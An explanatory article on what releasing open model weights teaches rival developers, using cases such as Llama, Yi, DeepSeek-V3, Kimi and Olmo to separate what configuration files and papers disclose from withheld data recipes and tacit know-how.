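# What releasing model weights teaches rivals about building the next frontier model

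## What a weight release contains and what it leaves out

An open-weight model is a large language model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its behaviour. Examples include Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison's blog post *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). The developers of most open-weight models withhold the training code and datasets, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats "open-weight" as a more accurate term for these models than "open source", which newspapers often use.

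A rival company that downloads an open-weight model can run it, alter it and build products on it, within the limits of the licence. It is harder to say whether the rival also learns how to build a successor, meaning a new model that matches or exceeds the released one, rather than an adapted copy. The weights are the end product of a process that takes months, and most of the files created along the way never leave the developer's computers.

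### How a developer makes a language model

Building a model begins with collecting text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes this stage in unusual detail because the non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes everything that goes into its Olmo models. The researchers collected web pages, code and academic PDFs and removed duplicates, which left a pool of 9 trillion tokens. They drew on this pool to make a training mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens, in which better documents appear more often.

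The tokenizer is a small program that cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a number from a fixed vocabulary. Developers choose the size of the vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) reports a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens for a model meant for phones and 250,624 for its larger models. The smaller vocabulary saves memory but splits the same text into more tokens.

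The developer then chooses an architecture, which is the structure of the network (its layers, their sizes and how they connect), fills it with random weights and starts pretraining. The model reads a batch of text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program measures how badly the model did with a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

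Here θ stands for all the weights, x_t for the token at position t, and T for the number of tokens. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. The program then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The number η is the learning rate. In practice the program also keeps running statistics for each weight, called the optimizer state, and uses them to adjust the size of each step. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights, Ettinger and colleagues used batches of 8 million tokens and a peak learning rate of 6 × 10⁻⁴. For their 7-billion-weight model, they halved both the batch size and the peak learning rate. Over 5.5 trillion tokens, the larger model went through more than 600,000 updates. From time to time the program saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint.

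After the main training run, most developers keep training with the same objective on better data and longer documents, a stage they call mid-training. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens for this stage and extended the text its largest model can handle from 32,000 tokens to 512,000. The result is a base model, which continues text well but does not yet behave as an assistant.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. It usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained separate copies on five domains (search, office work, tool use, science, and following instructions),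 merged their weights, and fixed the remaining weaknesses with another round of fine-tuning.

| Stage | What it leaves on disk | Usual treatment in an open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Cleaned text, filtering code, proportions of each source | Withheld |
| Tokenizer design | Vocabulary file | Published |
| Pretraining | Intermediate checkpoints, optimizer state, logs | Withheld |
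| Mid-training | Base model | Sometimes published |
| Post-training | Example answers, tasks, scoring programs, final model | Only the final model published |

A weight release doesn't always include the base model. Ettinger and colleagues point out that Alibaba never released one for Qwen3 32B, the open-weight model Ettinger's team most wanted to match. Anyone who wants to build on Qwen3 32B has to start from weights that Alibaba has already trained to act as an assistant.

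### The files in the download

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reserves the term "open-weight" for models released with at least the complete weights, the tokenizer, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input. For example, the repository for *gpt-oss-120b*, the larger of OpenAI's open models, contains a licence, a short usage policy, a readme, a template that formats conversations for the model, a configuration file of about 2 kilobytes, and the weights. The folder takes up 196 gigabytes because it stores the weights in several formats, and the other files together are small enough to email.

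Licences vary. OpenAI chose Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. Moonshot wrote its own for Kimi K3. Willison notes that this licence requires companies selling access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once their revenue passes $20 million over twelve months.

Many developers also publish a technical report on how they built the model, and the report can matter as much to a rival as the weights. These reports are optional, and Meta released Llama 4 without one (Stanford University, 2025).

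The configuration file is tiny, but it is the easiest part of the release to read. Software needs it to arrange the weights into a network, so it has to list the network's dimensions. Most large open models now use a mixture of experts, an architecture in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The table compares four of these models. DeepSeek-V3's values come from the documentation for EasyDeL, a software library; gpt-oss's come from SemiAnalysis, an analysis firm; and Kimi K3's come from its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

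| | DeepSeek-V3 | gpt-oss-120b | K2-Horizon 375B | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 36 | 61 | 93 |
| Numbers representing each token | 7,168 | 2,880 | 6,144 | 7,168 |
| Experts to choose from, per layer | 256 | 128 | 192 | 896 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Share of experts chosen | 3.1% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

With a few more values, a reader can calculate the entire weight count. In the largest K2-Horizon model, each expert consists of three matrices of 6,144 by 1,792 numbers, or 33.0 million weights. Each of 58 layers has 193 experts, including one that processes every token, so the experts hold 193 × 58 × 33.0 million, or about 369.7 billion weights. The attention matrices (through which tokens draw on one another), three ordinary layers and the routers that pick the experts bring the total to 376.1 billion, the same figure the K2 Team gives for the network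 without its input and output tables. Only nine of the 193 experts process a given token, so the same arithmetic gives 23.6 billion active weights, from which a rival can estimate what the model costs to run.

The file contains much less information about training. EasyDeL's list for DeepSeek-V3 includes two training-related fields, the spread of the random starting weights and the strength of a penalty that balances use of the model's experts. Both values are library defaults, so they don't show what DeepSeek used. The amount of data, its composition and the learning rate do not appear. The abstract of Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes a gain of about 2.5 times in scaling efficiency over the previous Kimi model to new architecture together with "refined training and data recipes". A rival can learn the architecture from the release files, but not the recipes.

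### What stays with the developer

Developers who publish everything give an idea of what the others hold back. The training data mixture is probably the most valuable item. The K2 Team chose its mixture by predicting how each candidate would score at full scale, rather than by running small experiments and taking the winner, and the prediction led it to use more web text. It also fitted a rule for setting learning rates across model sizes before starting the expensive runs.

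Finding the right training settings costs money. For one stage of post-training, Ettinger and colleagues tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 processors for 36 hours, or about 37,000 processor-hours in total. They explain that the theory of post-training is too undeveloped for them to skip the search. A company that already knew the right rate could have run the stage once.

Papers rarely report failures. When the K2 Team applied its mathematics training to its smallest model, the variety of the model's outputs collapsed, and the team had to alternate between mathematics and coding instead. Long training on agent tasks made its small models repeat themselves in loops, so the team added a stage to fix this. A rival who has only the final weights sees no sign that the models ever looped.

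Internal tests are another asset. Small experimental models score no better than chance on many benchmarks, which makes it hard to tell a good dataset from a bad one before the main training run. Ettinger and colleagues built their own test suite to get around this. The engineering needed to keep a cluster running is also an asset. Their 32-billion-weight model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, which they price at $2.75 million. That time includes crashes, restarts and at least a day lost to instability during reinforcement learning, but not the research, because they had worked out the recipe earlier on smaller models.

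### Open-weight and fully open

A fully open release adds the training data, the training code and usually the intermediate checkpoints. The best-known standard is the Open Source AI Definition from the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that also maintains the definition of open-source software. Version 1.0, from 2024, requires the developer to publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

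One standard for open source AI allows a developer who cannot share a dataset to provide a full description of its origin, selection and processing instead. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) records that this concession remains contested, and reserves "fully open source AI" for releases that include the data itself. Even the more lenient standard excludes most well-known models. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list OLMo, Pythia and BLOOM among the systems that qualify, and Llama, Mixtral and IBM's Granite among those that do not.

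*Puro-2B* (2026) distinguishes releases by whether an independent group could reconstruct the training run. An ordinary open-weight release does not allow this because it omits the exact training text, the order in which it was used and the complete training state. Several 2026 releases supply most of this material, including the Swiss model *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the model in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which was trained entirely on AMD processors, and K2-Horizon. K2-Horizon, released in November 2026, is the largest of the three. It includes six models with 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories.

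Complete recipes for strong models are already public, but not for the strongest ones. K2-Horizon's largest model scores 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of tool use, and beats four open-weight competitors. Moonshot reports 76.5 for Kimi K3 on the same test. The gap is approximate because each team ran its own evaluation, but a rival will not learn how to close it from K2-Horizon's repositories.

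Developers of open-weight models vary widely in how much they disclose beyond the weights. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from data sources to misuse policies, and the average was about 41. Open developers scored higher than closed ones overall, but IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30. Stanford CRFM's results page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), lists DeepSeek at 32 and Alibaba at 26. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, although the OSPO Alliance slides had placed its Granite models outside the open-source definition eleven months earlier.

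These scores are an imperfect guide to what rivals can learn. Publishing the weights earns one point out of a hundred, and many other points are for disclosures that don't help a competitor, such as water consumption and whistleblower protection. Only three indicators concern training methods, so even a superb engineering paper could add very little to a company's score. The low scores for data are more informative. Wan and colleagues find that training data is among the subjects companies are most opaque about, and one of their indicators is whether an outsider could replicate the dataset from its description.

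### Codified knowledge and tacit know-how

Even perfect disclosure would not transfer everything a team knows. Codified knowledge is knowledge written down in a form others can follow, such as a paper, a program or a configuration file. K2-Horizon is an attempt to codify nearly an entire project, including the pipelines that produced its data. The K2 Team says these pipelines are the part most rarely disclosed in open releases.

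Tacit know-how is the skill and judgement that a team has gained by experience and has not written down. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide by engineers at the company that hosts most open models, says that research papers "only show what worked". They leave out the late-night debugging sessions, the sudden jumps in the loss, and the subtle bug in the code that divides a model among processors. Some of this know-how was unwritten only because nobody had taken the trouble to record it, and the playbook records a good deal of it. The rest is harder to put into words. An engineer who has watched many training runs can often tell a harmless jump in the loss from the start of a failure, but may be unable to explain how.

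The Open Source Initiative's standard requires only enough information for a *skilled* person, who has to get that skill from somewhere else.

### Five ways to use a release

A rival can copy a released model's design. For its three mid-sized dense models (those without experts), the K2 Team took the number of layers, the width and the arrangement of attention heads from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which it called established baselines. The Olmo 3 tokenizer derives from one that OpenAI made. Such copying saves experiments and requires only a configuration file or a paper, but having the weights also lets anyone test the finished model and confirm that the design works.

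Rivals can also study the weights, by examining the numbers themselves or by measuring how the model behaves. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, collected 23,000 benchmark scores from 70 open-weight models built by other companies, identified which tests rank models alike, and used the result to design the suite that guided their own data choices. The team didn't learn from the scores how any of those models was made, but the scores helped them decide which tests to trust, a problem every developer faces.

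A more ambitious use of the weights is to infer the data and methods that produced them. This is difficult because, as the update rule above shows, the final weights are the sum of hundreds of thousands of small steps, and the file contains only the total. Some traces of the training remain, such as passages the model has memorised.

A rival can avoid the problem by learning from the model's outputs, which does not require knowing how the model acquired its abilities. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on text or probabilities that another, the teacher, produces. A rival can also distill a closed model through a paid interface, but with downloaded weights the owner cannot cut off access, and the rival can see the full probabilities for every token, which chat services normally hide.

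Finally, a rival can continue training from the released weights, which brings the largest and most easily measured saving. Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight model took 56 days, about 47 for the base model and nine for post-training, so a company that started from the published base would skip more than four-fifths of the schedule. It would also inherit the architecture, the tokenizer and every decision about data. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, compares the released model to a cake without its recipe: one can add icing but not change the ingredients. A developer who suspects that some source of text did harm cannot remove it and train again. Marcus is right about that, but his complaint concerns scientists and users who want to examine or rebuild a particular model. A competitor does not need to reproduce the same model. Ettinger and colleagues came close to matching Qwen3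 32B with roughly a sixth of the training tokens and without Alibaba's dataset.

Because these uses differ so much, evidence that a rival "built on" a release means little until it is clear what work the rival saved, whether the saving came from the weights or from the documents published with them, and what the rival still had to do. The K2 Team's use of Qwen3 is a simple case. Qwen3's published dimensions saved the team a search for good layer counts and widths, and Alibaba could have printed those dimensions in a paper while keeping the weights private. The team still had to supply a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, the training software and the learning rates, and do all of the post-training, which together make up nearly the whole job. Few cases are this clear, because the K2 Team names the model it drew on and most companies do not. Outsiders then have to rely on matching configuration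 values, which can reveal a copied design but not a borrowed dataset or a lesson learned from someone else's paper.

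## Llama: a shared template and an object of study

Llama is a family of language models that Meta has released for download since February 2023. Many later models resemble it so closely that reporters, and some of Meta's own staff, concluded that rivals had built on it. Meta published a paper on each of the first three generations, and two early followers published papers of their own. Readers can therefore compare what the followers used with what Meta's papers and weights contained.

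### What Meta disclosed with Llama 1 and Llama 2

*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) describes four models of 7 to 65 billion weights and gives most of the recipe for training them. It lists seven public data sources with the share of each, from 67% for filtered web pages to 2% for the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It also gives the dimensions of every model, the learning rates, the batch size and the optimizer settings. Training the largest model took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 processors. Using only the paper as a guide, the company Together and several academic groups imitated this data mixture source by source in RedPajama, a public dataset released in April 2023.

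Earlier work had recommended training a 10-billion-weight model on about 200 billion tokens, but Touvron and colleagues found that their 7-billion-weight Llama model was still improving after a trillion. Their 13-billion-weight model beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which is more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks. Meta released the weights to researchers, so a rival deciding whether to spend a million processor-hours training a small model for a long time could download the result and test it.

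Llama 2, which followed in July 2023, had better weights than Llama 1, but Meta disclosed much less about its training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that trains open models, quotes Meta's entire two-sentence description of the data. Meta wrote that it used "a new mix of data from publicly available sources", excluding data from its own products, and mentioned removing some sites that hold a lot of personal information. Meta also published code for loading and running the model, but not the code that trained it.

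### How much process the Llama 3 paper carries

Meta's Llama Team disclosed more in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The team trained a model of 405 billion weights on 15.6 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, almost 50 times as many as for the largest Llama 2. It still withheld the dataset but described the filters in detail. For example, it deleted any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. Staff who read samples saw that this also removed good text, but the team kept the rule because the models scored better. The final data mixture was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English.

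Some of the filtering depended on older weights. The team described what a good web page should contain, had Llama 2 judge a sample of pages against that description, and trained a small, fast classifier on the judgements. Anyone who had downloaded Llama 2 could have done the same, so finished weights can help in building a successor, though a rival had to know that the method worked.

The paper also explains how Meta chose the model's size. The team trained many small models, found the best trade-off between size and data at each compute budget, and fitted a rule for the best number of training tokens, N*, given a budget of C operations:

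N*(C) = A · C^α, with α = 0.53 and A = 0.29

Meta's team reports that its rule recommends 402 billion weights and 16.55 trillion tokens for its compute budget, but the printed constants give about 10.5 trillion tokens, and rounding explains only part of the gap. A rival could reuse the method but would have to rerun the small experiments to get usable constants. Another number in the recipe also seems unusable as printed. The learning rate is said to fall to zero over the final 40 million tokens, which is fewer than three updates at the stated batch size. The team used 40 billion tokens for similar experiments on a smaller model, so "million" is probably a misprint.

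The team did report some unexpected results. Adding training questions from two mathematics benchmarks at the end of pretraining raised the 8-billion-weight model's scores on those benchmarks by 24.0% and 6.4%, but made almost no difference to the largest model. A company that had tested the idea only on a small model would have wrongly concluded that it also helps large ones. The team also found that PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, needed more computing power and did worse than a simpler method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

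The section on operations comes closest to passing on experience. Over 54 days the training job stopped 466 times, about once every three hours. Meta had planned 47 of these stops. Of the rest, about 78% came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Only three stops needed substantial work by staff, because automated tools restarted the job, found slow processors and traced stalled communication. A rival can learn that it needs such tools and roughly how they work, but it still has to write them and find engineers who can run them.

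### Where Llama's design came from

Meta invented very little of Llama's architecture. Touvron and colleagues credited the main elements of Llama 1 to earlier work, and EleutherAI traced those of Llama 2, also to earlier work.

| Element | Purpose | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-normalisation with RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers entering each layer in a stable range | GPT-3 for the placement; Zhang and Sennrich (2019) for the formula |
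| SwiGLU | Supplies the non-linear step in each layer | Shazeer at Google (2020), then Google's PaLM |
| Rotary position embeddings (RoPE) | Encode the order of the tokens | Researchers at the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology (2021) |
| Grouped-query attention, from Llama 2 on | Saves memory by letting attention heads share data | Google Research (2023) |

The Llama Team made few architectural changes for the third generation and attributed the models' gains mainly to better data and larger scale. It avoided a mixture of experts because it expected an ordinary dense network to train more stably.

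### Yi and DeepSeek LLM

01.AI, a Chinese start-up founded by the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee, released its Yi models in November 2023. That month a developer noticed that Yi's architecture matched Llama's except for the names of two tensors, which are blocks of weights, and asked the company to restore Llama's names. 01.AI replied that Yi draws on the industry's best public results (TechNode, 2023). An employee added that the team had renamed the tensors for its experiments and not changed them back. In February 2024 the *New York Times* reported that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology.

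01.AI's paper, *Yi* (2024), confirms that the engineers started from Llama's code and states that they pretrained Yi from scratch on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. The table compares Yi's two sizes with the nearest models in the Llama 1 paper.

| | Llama 6.7B | Yi-6B | Llama 32.5B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 32 | 60 | 60 |
| Numbers representing each token | 4,096 | 4,096 | 6,656 | 7,168 |
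| Attention heads | 32 | 32 | 52 | 56 |
| Peak learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Training tokens | 1.0 trillion | 3.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 3.1 trillion |

Yi's smaller model has the same depth, width and number of heads as Llama's. The learning rates also match at both sizes. A weight file does not contain a learning rate, so if 01.AI took these rates from Meta, it took them from the paper. It may not have taken them from Meta at all, since both are round numbers that many teams use.

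01.AI lists three changes from Llama: grouped-query attention at both model sizes, a different setting for RoPE, and narrower SwiGLU layers, at 8/3 of the model's width instead of four times. The third is hardly a change, because Touvron and colleagues had already used two-thirds of four times the width, which is also 8/3. The larger differences are in the data. 01.AI started from CCNet, a public web-cleaning pipeline which Meta had also started from, and added its own filters for quality, coherence and safety, partly because the Chinese pages contained a lot of gambling and pornography. It also built its own tokenizer and training infrastructure, and its engineers checked every fine-tuning example, of which there were fewer than 10,000.

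EleutherAI concludes that Yi is no more "built on" Llama 2 than on models that nobody released, such as PaLM. This is right about invention, because 01.AI could have read about every component in earlier papers. But it understates how much testing 01.AI could avoid by knowing that a particular combination of published parts works at 65 billion weights. EleutherAI also notes that Llama had become the standard for open-model software, so a developer who used another layout or other names was at a disadvantage. Yi's compatibility with that software did come from the release, but it made the model easier to use without making it better.

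DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released DeepSeek LLM in the same month. Analytics India Magazine called its architecture "akin to LLaMA", and DeepSeek acknowledged in its paper on the model that the detailed design largely follows Llama's. DeepSeek also trained new weights, on about 2 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. Its 67-billion-weight model has 95 layers, compared with 80 in Llama's 65-billion-weight model.

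DeepSeek did not reuse Meta's training settings. As the survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023) recounts, its researchers ran experiments at eight compute budgets, with ten combinations of model size and data at each, and fitted rules for the batch size B and the learning rate η:

B = 0.2920 · C^0.3271  η = 0.3118 · C^−0.1250

DeepSeek took Llama's architecture but worked out for itself how to train it. Training a model of 67 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes roughly 8 × 10²³ operations, for which DeepSeek's rules give a batch of about 19 million tokens and a learning rate of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. Touvron and colleagues used 4 million tokens and 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ for their Llama model of similar size.

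### Did R1 use pieces of Llama?

Two years later, the same charge came from inside Meta. CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (December 2025) reported that some people at the company were upset that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 "incorporated pieces of Llama's architecture". CNBC's anonymous sources did not specify which pieces.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek made R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the two models have the same architecture. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes that architecture, which can be compared with Meta's account of its largest Llama 3 model.

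| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 405 billion | 671 billion |
| Weights active per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Layers | 126 | 61 |
| Numbers representing each token | 16,384 | 7,168 |
| Attention | Grouped-query, 8 key-value heads | Latent attention, compressed to 512 numbers |
| Main processing step in each layer | One dense block | 1 shared and 256 other experts (dense in the first 3 layers) |
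| Tokens predicted at each position in training | 1 | 2 |

Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 differ substantially in their attention. While generating text, a model stores numbers called keys and values for every token it has already read. Llama 3.1 405B stores 2,048 of them per token in each layer, or about 258,000 in total. DeepSeek-V3 stores a compressed version, with 512 numbers plus 64 for position in each layer, or about 35,000 in total. DeepSeek had introduced this method, called latent attention, in its previous model, DeepSeek-V2, where it had also tested its fine-grained experts. Meta's team had rejected the mixture-of-experts design for Llama 3.

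The two models share RMSNorm, RoPE and SwiGLU, all of which Meta had taken from others. Four of DeepSeek-V3's optimizer settings also match those Touvron and colleagues reported for Llama 1, but OpenAI had published the same four values for GPT-3 in 2020. If the complaint means that R1 contains something that originated with Llama, the published configurations don't support it.

The complaint fits some other DeepSeek models much better. Together with R1, DeepSeek released several smaller models made by distillation, which here meant fine-tuning other companies' weights on R1's outputs. Two of them started from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and kept Meta's entire architecture. The others started from Alibaba's Qwen. But R1 came first, and the fine-tuning transferred its reasoning ability to Meta's models. CNBC's sources may have had these models in mind, or the older DeepSeek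 LLM.

Later retellings broadened the claim. eWeek's *From ‘Llama’ to ‘Avocado’* (2025) cited CNBC but described frustration that foreign competitors, including Chinese labs, had used Llama's architecture to build rival tools. The Next Web's *What we can learn from Avocado* (April 2026) treated R1 and its distilled variants together as evidence that Llama had given a competitor "crucial leverage".

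Meta began to back away from open release. According to CNBC's sources, its next major model, codenamed Avocado, could be proprietary. They presented the anger over R1 as a secondary reason for the change. The main one was the poor reception of Llama 4 in April 2025, which led Meta to reorganise and hire new leaders who preferred a closed model. In July Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited safety risks and said that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Investors were also asking what return they would get on the $70 billion to $72 billion Meta planned to spend in 2025, and The Next Web suggests that Meta saw a closed model as a way to recover some of the cost.

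### Longer contexts, from Llama experiments to DeepSeek-V3

Yi and DeepSeek LLM drew on Llama's design. Other researchers experimented on Llama's weights, and some of the methods they found went into new models. One line of work concerned context length, the amount of text a model can handle.

RoPE is what limits the context. Before an attention head compares two tokens, the program groups the numbers that represent each token into pairs, and rotates each pair like a clock hand by an angle proportional to the token's position. The comparison then depends on the difference between the angles, and so on the distance between the tokens. In a head with d position-carrying numbers, pair i turns by this angle per token:

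θ_i = b^(−2i/d)

The base b is usually 10,000. When d is 64, as in DeepSeek-V3, the fastest hand goes round once every 6.3 tokens and the slowest takes about 47,000. If a model is trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, the slowest hand covers less than a tenth of its circle during training. In a longer text the slow hands reach angles that never occurred in training, and the model's predictions break down.

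Position interpolation solves this by dividing every position by a factor s, so that a text of 32,768 tokens spans the same angles as one of 2,048 did. In June 2023, researchers at Meta showed that Llama models could adapt to this change within 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. A hobbyist known as kaiokendev found the same method with Llama at about the same time. The method's drawback is that it also slows the fastest rotations, which the model relies on to tell neighbouring tokens apart.

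YaRN, which Peng and colleagues published later in 2023 and tested on Llama 2, treats the hands differently. It counts how many full turns each hand makes within the original context:

r_i = L · θ_i / 2π

Here L is the original length. If r_i is above an upper threshold β, the method leaves the hand alone, since the hand already completed many full circles during training. If r_i is below a lower threshold α, the method slows the hand by the full factor s. For hands in between, it mixes the two treatments. YaRN also rescales the attention scores slightly to keep a head's attention from spreading too thinly over the longer text.

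DeepSeek's engineers cite the YaRN paper for their method of extending DeepSeek-V3's context window, and they report using s = 40, α = 1 and β = 32. With the usual base of 10,000, these settings leave 11 of the model's 32 rotation frequencies unchanged, divide 9 by 40, and reduce the other 12 by smaller factors. The engineers then trained the model for 1,000 steps on texts of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on texts of 128,000. This took 119,000 processor-hours, about 4% of the total. OpenAI also used YaRN to extend the context window of its gpt-oss models to 131,072 tokens, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In both cases, the evidence linking experiments on Llama to a new model is the developer's own citation.

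Other developers extended the context more simply, by raising the base b of the rotary position encoding. Raising it from 10,000 to 500,000 hardly affects the fastest rotations but slows the slowest almost fiftyfold in a Llama-sized head. Both 01.AI and Meta's Llama Team credit this method to Xiong and colleagues, Meta researchers who developed it by continuing to train Llama 2. The Llama 3 paper mentions only the new base, but the configuration file Meta published with Llama 3.1 shows that the method also included a scaling factor of 8 and two thresholds that sort the rotations by speed, much as YaRN does.

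### Attention sinks, from open models to gpt-oss

The second line of work began with a fault in running models on very long conversations. To save memory, a program can keep the stored keys and values for only the most recent tokens. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues, including researchers from MIT and Meta, tested this in Llama 2 and three other families of open models. The models worked until the program discarded the first tokens, and then their predictions collapsed. Keeping just the first four tokens along with the recent ones restored the predictions. Replacing those four with line breaks worked almost as well, so the fix did not depend on the tokens' meaning.

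The explanation lies in the formula for attention. A head gives every earlier token j a score z_j and turns the scores into shares:

a_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

An attention head's shares always add up to one, so its attention has to go somewhere even when nothing in the text is relevant. Trained models learn to put it on the first tokens, which every later position can see. Xiao and colleagues called these tokens attention sinks. Without them, the surplus attention falls on tokens that carry real content, and the head adds unwanted information to the model's calculation.

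OpenAI built a remedy into gpt-oss. Each attention head has an extra learned number, c, in the denominator:

a_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(c) + Σ_k exp(z_k))

Suppose an attention head scores four tokens at −4 each. The ordinary formula gives each 25% of the attention, although none is relevant. With c = 0, each receives 1.7%, so almost none of the head's attention goes to them. The change especially suits gpt-oss because half of its layers attend to only the last 128 tokens, so in most long texts the first token is outside their range.

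The evidence for this link is a little weaker than for YaRN. OpenAI describes its design as "similar to" attention sinks and to off-by-one attention, an earlier proposal that amounts to fixing c at zero. The programmer Evan Miller published that proposal in July 2023, two months before Xiao and colleagues' paper, and reasoned mainly from the formula. OpenAI's engineers knew of both works, but they could have taken the idea from either, or found it themselves and cited both afterwards.

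### Do finished weights favour safety research?

Some people who work on AI safety argue that releasing weights helps their field more than it helps the race to build stronger models. They reason that capabilities research is mostly about how to train a model, and researchers can learn little about that from the finished weights. Much safety research, however, checks the properties of existing models, and researchers need the weights to do it. They add that the useful advances in software agents would have happened even if companies had offered their models only through paid interfaces.

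Critics of this view point to image generation. Stable Diffusion was never the best image model, but after its weights were released in 2022, outsiders quickly developed ways to control its pictures, merge models and keep characters consistent. Defenders reply that outsiders have produced nothing on that scale for language models, and that the gain from merging language models is probably close to zero.

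YaRN and attention sinks count against the argument's sharp division between checking and training. Xiao and colleagues opened up finished models to learn why they failed, which the argument treats as safety work, but their answer also suggested how to design the next model. Neither they nor Peng and colleagues could have worked through a paid interface, because they had to change how the models handled positions and stored tokens.

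The two examples are weaker evidence of how much rivals gained. Both concern the architecture, which a researcher can alter in a finished model and test with little compute, and neither gave anyone a better dataset or training recipe. Developers also had alternatives to YaRN. 01.AI raised the base instead and extended Yi's context from 4,000 tokens to 200,000 by training on 10 billion more tokens, though its team thought one or two billion would have been enough. Meta's researchers found both position interpolation and the higher base using their own company's models, so they did not need a public release. The release allowed more people to experiment, including hobbyists with no access to a laboratory's models.

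Two cases also do not settle the argument's central comparison, because safety researchers have used open weights too, and nobody has measured the benefits to the two fields on a common scale. The work on attention sinks does show a limit of studying a finished model. Xiao and colleagues suspected that a model trained with a dedicated sink token would not need to use the first words of a text as sinks. They could not confirm this with Llama 2's weights, so they pretrained small models with and without the extra token.

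## DeepSeek-V3: what Kimi K2 and Llama 4 took from it

DeepSeek-V3 contained much more of its developer's own work than Llama did, since most of what rivals copied from Llama had appeared in other groups' papers before Meta used it. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 with its weights and a detailed technical report, and two companies drew on it within seven months. Moonshot AI kept almost the entire architecture for Kimi K2, a larger and stronger model. Meta adopted the general idea of a mixture of experts for Llama 4 but departed from DeepSeek on many of the details, and it abandoned the largest Llama 4 model before release.

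### Routing and load balancing

In each of DeepSeek-V3's expert layers, a small router picks eight of the 256 experts for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the rule. The router stores a vector e_i for each expert and compares it with u, the vector that represents the token at that point in the network:

s_i = sigmoid(u · e_i)

The sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The layer sends the token to the eight experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores.

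Without correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which then learn faster and attract still more tokens while the others stay undertrained. Uneven loads also waste hardware. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 processors, and those that finish early have to wait for the busiest. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, known as an auxiliary loss, to the quantity that training minimises. Too strong a penalty makes the model worse by pushing tokens towards experts that suit them less well.

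DeepSeek relied mainly on a different method, which gives each expert a bias b_i. The router picks the eight experts with the highest s_i + b_i. After every training step, the program lowers the bias of each overloaded expert by a small amount γ and raises the bias of each underloaded one by the same amount. Suppose an overloaded expert scores 0.62 for some token and an underloaded one scores 0.60. With γ = 0.001, DeepSeek's setting for most of the run, the second expert overtakes the first after 11 steps. The bias affects only the choice of experts, and the original scores still determine how much each output counts. DeepSeek also kept a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, corrects the common belief that V3 has no such loss.

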